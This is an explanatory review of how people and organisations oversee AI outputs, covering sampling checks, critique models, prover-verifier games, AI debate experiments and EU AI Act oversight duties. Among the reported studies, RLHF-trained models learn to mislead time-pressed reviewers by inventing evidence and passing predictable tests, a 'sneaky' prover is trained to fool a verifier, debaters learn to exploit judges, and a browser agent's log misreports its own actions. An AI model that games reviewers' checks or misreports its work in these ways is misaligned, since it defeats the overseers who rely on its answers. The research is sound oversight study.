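| Review | Checks | Faultless rotas that survive, if 98% of checks are correct | If 99.5% are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, at least 4 violations in a bad rota | 14 | 75% | 93% |
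| Random, at least 2 violations | 29 | 56% | 86% |
| Random, at least 1 violation | 59 | 30% | 74% |
| Every requirement once | 20 | 67% | 90% |

When a rota has a single violation, checking all 20 requirements once is better than drawing them at random, because it takes a third of the work, always includes the violated requirement and rejects fewer good rotas. Crossing off each requirement after checking it would reduce the 14 random checks to 10, but the manager would still have to check all 20 to get the chance of missing the violation below 5%.

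Random checks are good at exposing answers that are wrong in many places but often miss a single error. If AI systems make fewer mistakes in each bad answer as they improve, people will need more checks to catch a bad answer.

A longer review also gives a tired reviewer more chances to reject a good answer. If the manager was right 98% of the time on the first seven checks but only 90% of the time on the next seven, they would accept a faultless rota about 42% of the time. Looking again at each apparent violation before rejecting the rota would help more. If the second look were independent of the first, 15 checks would keep the chance of accepting the four-violation rota below 5% and let through over 99% of faultless ones. But someone who has misread a shift pattern once may well misread it again, so a colleague should take the second look.

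Zhang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about a schedule with 100 requirements. If the reviewer performs 90% of checks correctly and must allow for a single violation, accepting the schedule at the 5% level takes 332 passed checks. Even a schedule that meets every requirement would almost certainly fail at least one of those checks through reviewer error. If the reviewer picks a requirement at random in only one round in five and spends the rest following up suspicions, the number rises to 1,663. Checking each requirement once would be simpler, but it would need its own analysis of the reviewer's mistakes.

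Random checks work much better when each one can expose an error anywhere in the answer. If an AI multiplies two large tables of numbers, called matrices, a verifier can use Freivalds' check to test the product against a random string of zeros and ones. A product with any wrong entry fails this test at least half the time. In a worked example, Zhang and colleagues wanted to accept false claims at most 5% of the time and true ones at least 90% of the time. Only a review of exactly five such checks met both targets, accepting at most 3.3% of false claims and at least 91% of true ones. Redoing the whole multiplication once missed the first target, with limits of 6.2% and 94%. These results depend on invented figures for human error, and when the researchers halved the mental load they had assumed for the full multiplication, it met both targets too.

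Their simulations used only language models, with no human participants. One model answered questions, and a second challenged its answers and accepted or rejected them. On 198 graduate-level science questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed. The answers that Haiku accepted unchanged were right 93.5% of the time, compared with 51.1% for the rest. When the researchers told Sonnet to defend wrong answers, Haiku accepted only 6 to 9% of them.

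On 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers and 25% of its right ones, so its approval was no sign that an answer was right. A stronger pair of models did better on the same questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, reviewing GPT-5.5, accepted 37% of wrong answers and 74% of right ones. The reviewing models performed no prescribed checks and kept no running total of evidence, so these results don't test the two theorems, but they suggest that questioning an AI is of little use to a reviewer who can't judge the replies.

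### Judges who see one step

An argument is harder to check in parts than a rota. Ought (2020), a research organisation, tested whether people could evaluate an argument when each person saw only one step. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert, made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, and supported the claim with smaller claims and quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Other participants then judged single steps, such as whether certain quotations supported one of the smaller claims. The researchers accepted the main claim only if every step looked valid.

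The experiment produced 2,722 judgments of 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. People who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With the two-level arguments, the method accepted 10 of the true claims and one of the false ones. But the researchers chose the rule for combining judgments after seeing the data, to keep false acceptances low. Under another reasonable rule, about 40% of the claims the method accepted were false. People often rated the same step very differently, so the outcome depended heavily on how the researchers combined the ratings.

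Judges were particularly bad at noticing missing evidence. They had overlooked it in eight of the nine accepted false claims that the researchers examined. One claim was that Ebert was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world even though China had banned the film. Supporting claims established that the film was political, that it criticised Chinese communism and that Ebert was excited about its spread. Each seemed to help, but none showed that the politics excited him, and in fact he was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could reply only with quotations, and no quotation could show that evidence was missing.

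This is why it matters that the rota's list of requirements is complete. A rota that meets all 20 requirements on a complete list is valid. But the parts of an argument can all be true without supporting its conclusion, so somebody also has to check how they fit together.

### Making flaws easier to find

A reviewer can also get help deciding where to look. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models at OpenAI to write critiques of summaries. One summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique noted that the setting was a video game. A reader who had missed this could confirm it from the story's last line, which names the king "Minecraft Steve".

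People given the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people without them, including 50% more of the flaws that human writers had deliberately hidden in misleading summaries. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, even though their own summaries were harder to fault. But the models seemed to detect some flaws they couldn't explain, and this gap did not clearly shrink as they got larger. The increase in flaws found doesn't show how often critiques led people to reject a summary that was good enough, which an overseer would also need to know.

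Developers can instead train a model to write answers that are easier to check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows why this might be necessary. When the researchers trained a model only to get primary-school maths problems right, its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and people who had 45 seconds to judge each one became slower and less accurate.

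The researchers then trained two models against each other. A small verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger prover alternated between a helpful role, which rewarded correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and a "sneaky" role, which rewarded convincing but incorrect ones. Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and the helpful solutions became more accurate. People with the same time limit also judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately, although no people took part in the training.

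The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness. The method needs known right answers to train on, and the researchers tried it on only one easy set of problems. It worked poorly when the verifier was as large as the prover or ten thousand times smaller. The evidence that people found the sneaky solutions harder to judge came from a pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially flawed.

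### Training on human approval

Developers commonly train chatbots to produce answers that people approve of, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If people approve of some wrong answers, this training rewards the model for producing them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on reviewers. In one task, 35 people experienced in reading and answering questions had three minutes to judge a model's answer about a long passage. In the other, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it.

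| Task and source of the reward | Catch rate before training | Catch rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 59% | 35% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 53% | 30% |
| Programming, passing two simple tests | 70% | 52% |

The models hardly became more accurate with training, but people approved their answers more often. Reviewers still checked carefully. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

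On the reading task, the trained models had become better at inventing evidence and at defending a wrong answer consistently. On the programming task, the researchers had noticed in a pilot study that people usually ran only two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest available tests, as a stand-in for human approval. The trained model then wrote wrong programs that passed every test the reviewers thought of. One passed all of its reviewer's tests but only 27% of the complete set. The untrained model's program for the same problem failed its reviewer's first test but passed 58% of the complete set.

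Like the manager with the rota, these reviewers checked parts of an answer, but their checks were predictable. A check is sound only if a false claim has a known chance of failing it, whatever the AI does. Simple tests stop being sound once training has selected for programs that pass them. The trained programs were also harder to read, so the reviewers depended more on their tests. A model trained on whether its answers were actually correct misled people far less often when it was wrong.

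Being able to inspect the model might not have helped either. Wen and colleagues tried a method that examines a model's internal activity. It had previously detected deliberately sabotaged programs almost perfectly, but on their own model it did little better than guessing.

The models were small, and much stronger ones already existed in 2024. The programming reward was also much cruder than one a real developer would use, so the size of the drop may not carry over to current products. But the incentive exists wherever developers reward answers for looking right to people who are short of time.

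### What people check when nobody tells them

People don't usually choose their checks at random. In workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), people with domain expertise oversaw an AI that graded students' tests. Most began by regrading everything. Others picked tests with full marks or none, expecting the AI to do worse on them, or tests they thought especially important. Checking where errors seem likely is sensible if the overseer is right about where they are, but it gives no assurance about ordinary tests with middling marks, so it would be useful to check a few random ones too.

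In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI coding agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it failed visibly, and sometimes it contained a defect that the available checks did not reveal. People readily noticed the visible failures. They often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, because they ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect or misread the evidence when they had it. A generic check of this kind has a *b* close to 1, so passing it is almost no evidence that the code is correct.

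*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. One participant read in the agent's log that it had put three items in a shopping basket and believed it, although the basket on the screen held only two. The basket was an independent record against which the participant could have checked the agent's own account.

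The researchers later designed an interface that listed each task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made, which is close to giving reviewers a list of the rota's requirements. In a test with 12 people, it helped them find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than people using the original interface were. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate gain in accuracy. Still, people given a list of requirements may not check them properly, and the list may reassure them even when they haven't.

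A second AI could carry out the checks, but it can fail in the same two ways as a person. *EngTrace* (2025) tested models that score each step of an engineering solution. The best one ranked steps well overall, yet three out of four errors it flagged in solutions with correct answers were false alarms. In *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026), AI judges looked for the step where a coding agent had gone wrong, and letting them see what happened afterwards shifted the blame to later steps. People may or may not do the same, but someone who has to approve an agent's action before it happens won't have that later evidence anyway.

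### When the parts do not settle the whole

Nobody has yet tested whether people can perform the checks in Zhang and colleagues' protocol reliably enough for its guarantees to apply. The researchers propose an experiment that would compare one overall review with a series of small checks, giving people the same claims, records and total time in both cases. This would show whether smaller checks reduce mistakes enough to make up for the larger number of checks.

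The guarantee also covers only one review of one fixed answer. If the manager rejects a rota and the AI submits another, the manager has to check the new one from scratch. If the AI submits ten bad rotas in a row and the manager has an independent 5% chance of accepting each one, the chance of accepting at least one is about 40%. Any agent that keeps revising its work until someone approves it creates this problem.

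Checks also apply to the claim as written, which may differ from what the organisation wanted. For example, a rota can meet every listed requirement and still leave two trainees alone on a Saturday because nobody thought to forbid it.

Many professional judgments have no complete list of parts to check. The pharmacist can check that an AI used the right body weight and the latest kidney results, and that the patient takes no drug that would interact with vancomycin. The dose can still be wrong when all of these are right, because the difficult part is deciding how much each fact should count in a frail patient whose condition is changing. Ought had a similar problem with film reviews. A paragraph could make it clear that Ebert liked a film even though no single sentence said so, and short quotations could not convey the effect of the whole paragraph.

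In such cases, checking parts gives the overseer better grounds for rejecting an answer than for accepting it. If the AI based its dose on another patient's blood test, the pharmacist has enough reason to stop it. But the pharmacist still has to judge the dose after confirming that the blood test is the right one.

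## Judging between opposing AI arguments

The manager reviewing the pharmacy rota needed up to 20 checks because they didn't know which requirement the rota might violate. If a second AI found a violation and pointed it out, the manager would need to check only that requirement. Debate applies this idea to harder questions by having two AIs argue for opposing answers and a less informed judge decide between them.

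*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AIs debate before a human judge. Both AIs see a question and state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things. One AI wins only if the other loses. In the paper's example, one AI recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other Bali. The judge prefers Bali, which sounds warmer, until the first AI objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to compare everything about the two places, because each AI picks the objection it expects to be decisive.

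A debate can also reduce a large question to a small one. Suppose an AI says how many prime numbers there are below about a million. The judge can't recount them, but the opponent can ask for separate counts of the lower and upper halves and say which is wrong. The first AI then splits that half, and so on. After 20 rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test. Irving and colleagues prove that with perfect debaters, a judge who can do only quick computations can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Without an opponent, the judge can settle only problems whose answers are quick to check.

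Debate was originally proposed as a way to train AI. If honest answers win debates, rewarding an AI for winning should make it honest, and it could later answer questions without an opponent. An overseer could also use a debate to decide a single case. Most experiments measure whether the judge picks the right answer, which matters for both uses.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, which Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) defined in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. In consultancy, a single expert, human or AI, argues for an answer chosen at random by the researchers, so it is wrong half the time. The judge can ask questions but hears no opponent. This represents a worst case for a chatbot trained on human approval, which may have learned to sound right even when it is wrong. In a milder version called open consultancy, the AI argues for the answer it favours.

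A judge who always agrees with an ordinary consultant is right half the time, so ordinary consultancy is fairly easy to beat. A judge who always agrees with an open consultant is right as often as the AI is, and beating that rate is the stricter standard of success for human review.

### Where the argument for debate can fail

Irving and colleagues' central claim is that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. This holds only if the opponent can find a flaw in a false claim and show it to the judge, and the judge recognises it as a flaw.

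Even capable opponents miss flaws. Michael and colleagues staged debates between people and examined the cases where the judge chose wrongly. In 46% of them, the debater with the right answer had overlooked an important argument or piece of evidence. Two AIs may also miss the same error if they both learned from the same mistaken hospital records. Finding a flaw can also take too much work. For example, an opponent has to know the right count to say which half of a count is wrong. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out that the original theory allowed the honest debater an exponential number of computational steps. They design debates that an honest AI can win with far less computation than its opponent, but their result is theoretical and assumes idealised debaters.

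An opponent may also know that a conclusion is false without being able to show where the argument goes wrong. Suppose an AI defends a dose with an argument of 200 small steps, and the opponent thinks each step is 99% likely to be right. If those doubts are independent, the chance that all 200 steps are right is only about 13%, but no single step looks bad enough to attack. The opponent could say there must be a mistake somewhere, but the same complaint would apply to an equally long argument for a true claim. Researchers call this the obfuscated-arguments problem. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how debate training could produce honest systems, and its case depends on an assumption about this problem.

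The judge also needs evidence that neither debater can fake. Irving and colleagues note that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin stays hidden. A judge would have the same problem if two AIs argued about an unpublished drug trial, but a pharmacist judging a dispute about Monday's blood test can settle it by opening the chart.

A judge who sees both arguments may still choose for the wrong reasons. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 369 people judged debates about detective stories. The study found that a persuasive style shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether or not that side was right.

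### Debates about a text the judge cannot read

Debate has worked best when the debaters could see something the judge could not. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, 19 people, most of them university debaters, argued about science-fiction stories or judged the arguments. The judges couldn't read the stories, but debaters could show them short quotations that the software marked as genuine. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, in which one person argues for a single answer. The debates were also about a third shorter. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate did no better than consultancy. Khan and others (2024) later found that debates between language models helped human and AI judges in the same hidden-text setting. But when Kenton and others (2024) tested AI judges on tasks with no hidden text, debate did not reliably beat having the judge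 answer directly. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that debate's advantage also shrinks when the judge can read the passage. Some of the early gains may therefore have come from showing judges the decisive quotations, which is less useful to an overseer who already has the relevant documents.

### Lay people judging unfamiliar science

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate without a hidden text. Their 507 participants, recruited online, had no special knowledge of the ten scientific and technological topics, which included supersonic aircraft, quantum computers and mirror-image molecules. Each person chose between two statements, one true and one false, and said how confident they were. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude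 Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each copy defended one statement in three turns of at most 100 words.

In one debate, two AIs argued over whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, limiting an existing market, or had funded exploratory research and given up. The first account was true, and the AI defending it cited Concorde. Its opponent replied that a government can't ban something that doesn't exist.

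| Arrangement | Judgments | Right before | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 127 people | 52.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AIs | 105 people | 50.5% | 57.1% |
| Debate, then a majority vote of three | 72 groups | 43.1% | 62.5% |
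| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Only the gains in the second row and the last two rows were statistically significant. The main result for debate therefore rests on 92 of the 507 participants. Of these, 19 switched from the wrong statement to the right one and four switched the other way. In consultancy, where people heard from a single persuasive adviser, switches in each direction roughly cancelled out, so people became no more accurate overall, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

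Before showing people the specific statements, the researchers asked them a general question, such as whether anyone had built an aircraft that could reliably fly faster than sound. They aimed for roughly equal numbers of people with true and false general beliefs, and if one group was too large, they randomly removed some of its responses. If nearly everyone had started with the right belief, a high score after the debate could have reflected what people already knew, and debate would have had few errors to correct.

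This balancing also helps explain why accuracy before the debate was below 50%. The researchers wrote each false statement to fit the false general belief, so people who held that belief chose the right statement only 20% of the time. After the debate, they chose it 44% of the time, which is still below chance. Accuracy among people who began with the true belief rose from 62% to 70%. Much of the 16-point gain therefore came from misinformed people moving closer to chance. With only 92 people, the 95% interval around the final 57.6% runs from about 47% to 68%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing.

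The evidence that debate beats consultancy is weaker than the evidence that debate improved people's first answers. The consultancy group started ten points higher, partly because more of its members held the true general belief, so it had fewer errors to correct. The groups' final scores differ by about nine points, with a 95% interval of roughly −6 to 24 based on the published figures.

Even taken at face value, 57.6% accuracy would be a weak safeguard. If one side of each debate defends the answer an AI has proposed, and the judge is equally good at spotting the right side whichever it is, the judge will catch 57.6% of the AI's wrong answers but override 42.4% of its right ones. This review improves on the AI only if the AI is right less than 57.6% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4, an older and weaker model than the debaters, chose the right statement about 85% of the time before seeing any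 debate. Most participants would have done better by accepting its answer. They could also have looked up many of the facts, but the researchers told them not to, because debate is meant for questions that people can't settle that way.

Confidence after the debate helped identify correct judgments. When Carro and colleagues combined the debate and discussion groups, 61% of all judgments were right, compared with 75% of those made with a confidence of at least 85. But only 28% of judgments were that confident, so an organisation that acted only on them would have to settle the other 72% of cases another way.

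### Several judges instead of one

The two voting results have a simple mathematical explanation. If each judge is right with probability *p* and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right with probability

*p*²(3 − 2*p*)

If three people are each right 59% of the time, their majority vote is right about 63% of the time, close to the 62.5% in the experiment. If each is right only 41% of the time, the majority is right about 37% of the time, so voting lowers accuracy. In groups where most members had started with a false general belief, even the confidence-weighted vote reached only 44% after the debate, compared with 86% in the other groups.

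Carro and colleagues formed the groups of three afterwards, from people who had read the same debate separately. No group actually voted, so the results show what voting could have done with these judgments. Discussion did not improve accuracy. People who talked to one another after the debate were right 63.0% of the time before the conversation and 62.2% after it, while their confidence rose from 66 to 71. It therefore seems better to collect the judgments before anyone talks.

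AI judges reading the same debates had mixed results. Accuracy rose from 85% to 90% for GPT-5.2, fell from 85% to 79% for Claude Sonnet 4 (not a statistically significant change), and fell from 72% to 48% for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model. Moving from three AI judges to seven did not reliably help. On panels made up of copies of one model, judges in the minority tended to give in to the majority, and did so more often when they were right than when they were wrong. Discussion improved accuracy on panels of seven judges drawn from different models, but the researchers also gave those judges different personal backgrounds, so either difference could explain the improvement. Many of the AIs probably knew the facts from their training, which left less for the debate to add.

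### Judges who already have an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) examined how people judge claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many have strong feelings. The researchers recruited 34 Americans with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged whether specific claims were true, such as one comparing homemade cloth masks with surgical ones. GPT-4o played both the debaters and the consultant, and the researchers gave it reference sources to cite. Judges could ask questions over three rounds, and a case took about 11 minutes.

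Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with consultancy barely changed, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Among people with mainstream views, final accuracy was 15 points higher with debate than with consultancy. Among sceptics, the difference was 5 points and not statistically significant, because consultancy helped them too. There were 448 judgments of each kind, but they came from only 68 people, so they are weaker evidence than 448 judgments from separate people.

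The consultancy results show that a single adviser with no opponent can often mislead a judge. Judges who started out right switched to the wrong answer 51% of the time when the consultant argued for it. They could tell good arguments from bad ones to some extent, since judges who started out wrong switched to the right answer 75% of the time when the consultant argued for that. With debate, judges switched from right answers to wrong ones far less often.

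In both experiments, the consultant was wrong half the time, which would be very poor for a real product. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied a more realistic case, in which people knew that the AI was usually right. In the first experiment, 192 people answered difficult questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, and could question a chatbot for as long as they liked. When asked directly, the AI answered three of every four questions correctly. Half the participants first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers.

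People who read both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who did not. Neither group beat the AI's 75%, and the planned tests showed no overall benefit from the arguments. But people who read them moved less towards the AI's answer and were more accurate on the questions the AI got wrong. The researchers saw no matching drop in accuracy on questions the AI got right, but they had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating.

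Their second experiment tested whether people could correct the AI if they had more time. They paid 106 freelancers to read GPT-4's answers to 48 questions each and research every question for about 20 minutes. Half also got a list of questions to investigate, written by GPT-4, but it didn't help. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it. In both groups, research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that finding support for any of the AI's claims made people surer of its conclusion. Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, and two of them outscored everyone who had seen GPT-4's answers. Ten people are too few to show that the AI's answers held the others back, but their scores are a reason to doubt that reading the answers first helped.

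Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with any such method than with open consultancy from a modern frontier model. The 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues doesn't provide one, because its consultant argued for assigned answers instead of choosing which to defend.

### When a critic is useful

In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, one AI proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a second AI, the critic, could agree or disagree with it. A weaker AI judged whether the solution was correct. The judge could see the whole problem and the solution, as overseers often can in their work. In the comparison condition, the same proposer defended its solution without a critic.

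With three of the five combinations of models, the critic raised judges' scores on a measure that counts performance on correct and incorrect solutions equally, so a judge couldn't do well by approving everything. In those three, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected hardly any more of the right ones, so they were better at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

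Debate helped in the three combinations where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge tested the critic's claims, for instance by working through an input that was supposed to break a program. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less after hearing the critic, summarising the objection rather than testing it. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, and all the judges were AIs, but the pattern fits the human experiments on checkable explanations.

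One independent critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, which helps anyone short of time. Rebuttals may still matter in training, where the aim is to change how the AI behaves. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kenton and others in which debate training reduced reward hacking. They also cite a study in which it improved accuracy on mathematics but taught the debaters to exploit the judge.

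### What a professional could use

Most assistants that professionals use are closest to open consultants, which give the answer they favour and defend it. Nobody argues the other side unless the overseer arranges it. A pharmacist, for example, could ask the assistant for the best case against the dose it recommended, which takes one more request and no technical access. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' study read something similar, since a single AI had written the arguments for both answers.

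A standing opponent would be harder to use well. Suppose a dosing system is right 95% of the time and a second AI has to argue against every dose. The opponent would be arguing for a wrong answer in 95 of every 100 cases. A pharmacist who picked the right side 84% of the time, as Michael and colleagues' judges did, would correct about four of the five errors but overturn about 15 right doses, lowering accuracy from 95% to 84%. The pharmacist could avoid some of this by remembering how reliable the system is and demanding strong evidence before overriding it. Reading three rounds of 100 words from each side would also take about two and a half minutes per order, or 100 minutes for forty orders.

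A critic that objects only when it disagrees would raise fewer false alarms and give the pharmacist less to read, but the pharmacist may mistake the lack of an objection for confirmation that a dose is correct. If the critic shares half of the dosing system's errors, it will fail to flag half of the wrong doses.

In most of these experiments, exactly one of the two answers was right. If two AIs argue for 750 and 1,000 milligrams when the patient needs 500, a pharmacist who accepts the better argument still approves the wrong dose. But a pharmacist knows the subject and can check the patient's chart, whereas the lay judges had little more than the debaters' words. Either difference could change the results considerably, and none of these experiments took place in a workplace. Srinivasan and Thomason came somewhat closer by showing doctors reasons to doubt an AI's diagnosis, but they used only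 written cases.

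## What an organisation must add to individual review

Explanations, confidence scores and opposing arguments all depend on one person noticing that an output is wrong. In several of the experiments, people missed more than half of the AI's errors. An organisation can add safeguards that work even when its reviewer misses something. European law requires some of these safeguards, but it relies mainly on the individual overseer.

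### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act divides the duties for high-risk systems between the company that develops the system (the provider) and the organisation that uses it (the deployer). The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, as the European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out. The Commission's *Article 26* page lists the deployer's duties, and the table compares the main ones with what the pharmacist who reviews vancomycin doses can do.

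| Duty | What the pharmacist can do without inspection access |
|---|---|
| Art. 14: the provider enables overseers to understand the system's capacities and limits and to detect anomalies | Read the stated limits and check doses against charts and blood tests, but not confirm that the stated limits are complete |
| Art. 14: the provider enables overseers to stay aware of automation bias | Learn about the bias, which doesn't reveal which doses are wrong |
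| Art. 14: the provider enables overseers to interpret outputs correctly | Learn what a score is supposed to mean, and test it slowly against outcomes |
| Art. 14: the provider enables overseers to override the system or stop it | Do both, if the software allows it |
| Art. 26: the deployer chooses overseers with competence, training and authority, and supports them | Contribute knowledge of dosing, but rely on the hospital for training, time and backing |
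| Art. 26: the deployer monitors the system and suspends its use if it may present a risk | Report suspicious doses, but not see a pattern across the hospital |

The pharmacist can meet the duties about power much more easily than those about knowledge. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard by itself. The doctors in Pakistan who had AI training still did worse when ChatGPT's advice contained errors.

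Neither article sets a catch rate or requires anyone to measure one. A hospital could appoint a trained pharmacist, give them a stop button and never find out whether they notice wrong doses. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, similarly criticised the draft Act for demanding effective oversight but giving little guidance on how to achieve it. The Commission still has to write guidelines on applying both articles.

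As of December 2026, neither article applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July, until 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include education and employment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules. The National Law Review gives medical devices as an example. The articles would therefore apply to an essay-grading program earlier than to a dosing system that counts as a medical device.

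A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The same regulation weakened the duty to train staff, so organisations must now take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient.

Hospitals may need the extra time. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, cite an EU study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for their obligations. Their guide, published in June, gives the old deadline of August 2026.

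### Planning for overseers who fail

Laux proposes that organisations design oversight on the assumption that overseers will sometimes be incompetent or have bad incentives. The idea, which he calls institutionalised distrust, comes from democratic theory. Citizens can have good reason to trust a government because its institutions don't take officials' honesty for granted.

Laux derives six principles from this: justification, periodical mandates, collective decisions, limited competence of institutions, justiciability and accountability, and transparency. A hospital might apply them by having pharmacists record why they accepted an unusual dose, renewing each overseer's appointment only after a test, and assigning the hardest cases to two people. It could also keep the team that bought the system from judging its performance, let patients challenge decisions, and publish error rates. These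 hospital examples are illustrations, and Laux wrote mainly with public institutions in mind.

Laux also distinguishes overseers who can change a decision as it is made from those who review it afterwards, for instance by checking logs. He expects both to be prone to incompetence and bad incentives, so an audit committee doesn't solve these problems if its members can't interpret the logs or would rather not find a fault.

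Gaube and colleagues divide the work further in their example of an AI that looks for bleeding in head scans. Radiologists review what the AI flags, a senior radiologist audits decisions, and clinical safety officers watch for a decline in the system's performance. A compliance officer might use patients' reports to require retraining. They also describe three increasingly demanding goals: taking over when the AI reaches its limits, detecting its errors, and achieving better results together than either human or AI could alone. A hospital that needs only the first can choose a different arrangement from one that needs the third.

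### Pooling cases

An organisation can detect patterns that no single overseer can. Suppose the dosing system's error rate doubles from 5% to 10%. An 80% chance of detecting this, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, requires the outcomes of about 170 doses. A pharmacist who handles ten a week would need four months to collect them, while 17 such pharmacists pooling their results would need a week. Detecting the same increase among dialysis patients, if they receive a tenth of the doses, would take one pharmacist more than three years and the group ten weeks.

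Pooling decisions also helps when nobody knows the right answers. In the heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, few participants mentioned unprompted that the AI was getting worse. But the published accuracy figures imply that the group agreed with it in somewhere between 71% and 91% of cases in the first block and only 42% in the last. Each block contained 480 decisions, so a department that pooled them would have seen the drop.

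A fall in agreement between staff and the AI gives the hospital a reason to find out whether the AI or the staff got worse. The hospital also needs to check a random sample of accepted doses, because staff may be accepting the AI's errors. And it has to record which version of the system produced each dose, because otherwise the older version's results could mask a change in performance after an update.

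Article 26 requires deployers to keep the automatic system logs under their control for at least six months. At ten doses a week, six months of logs covers about 260 doses, which is enough to detect a doubling from 5% to 10% but far too few to rule out an error rate of one in a thousand. The logs contain the system's outputs but may not show what happened to the patients, so the hospital may have to link them to laboratory results itself.

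### Deferral and second readers

A hospital can also reduce how much its overseer has to review. It could require the system to hand a case to the overseer whenever its confidence falls below a threshold, and let the other cases proceed without review.

Suppose the system gets 950 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions right, and half of its 50 errors are among the 100 decisions with the lowest confidence. An overseer who catches half of the errors they review, but also overrides 10% of the right answers, would lower accuracy from 95% to 88% by reviewing everything. If they reviewed only the 100 doubtful cases, they would correct 12.5 errors and introduce 7.5, raising accuracy to 95.5%. Reviewing these cases helps because 25% of them are errors, compared with 5% of all decisions.

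This depends on the confidence scores ranking cases well, and it leaves 25 errors among the 900 cases that nobody reviews. The doubtful cases may also be hard for people. If the overseer caught only 40% of the errors in them and overrode 15% of the right answers, the review would lower accuracy slightly. The hospital could also require the system to defer, whatever its confidence, for every child, every dialysis patient and every dose above a fixed limit. It could set these rules without knowing anything about the model's internals.

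A second reader can make review safer or more accurate, depending on how the two readers' decisions are combined. In the table, the system is again 95% accurate, and both readers have the same rates as the overseer above. In the first three rows, their errors are independent.

| Rule | Catch rate | False-override rate | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 50% | 10% | 88% |
| Override if either reader objects | 75% | 19% | 81% |
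| Override only if both object | 25% | 1% | 95.3% |
| Override only if both object, with shared mistakes | 40% | 5% | 92% |

Letting either reader object catches the most errors, but it also rejects almost a fifth of the right answers. Requiring both to object raises accuracy above the AI's own, but lets three-quarters of the errors through. In the last row, the second reader supports 80% of the first reader's correct objections and half of the mistaken ones, perhaps because they trained together. They catch more errors than in the row above, but agree on so many mistaken objections that they no longer improve on the AI's accuracy.

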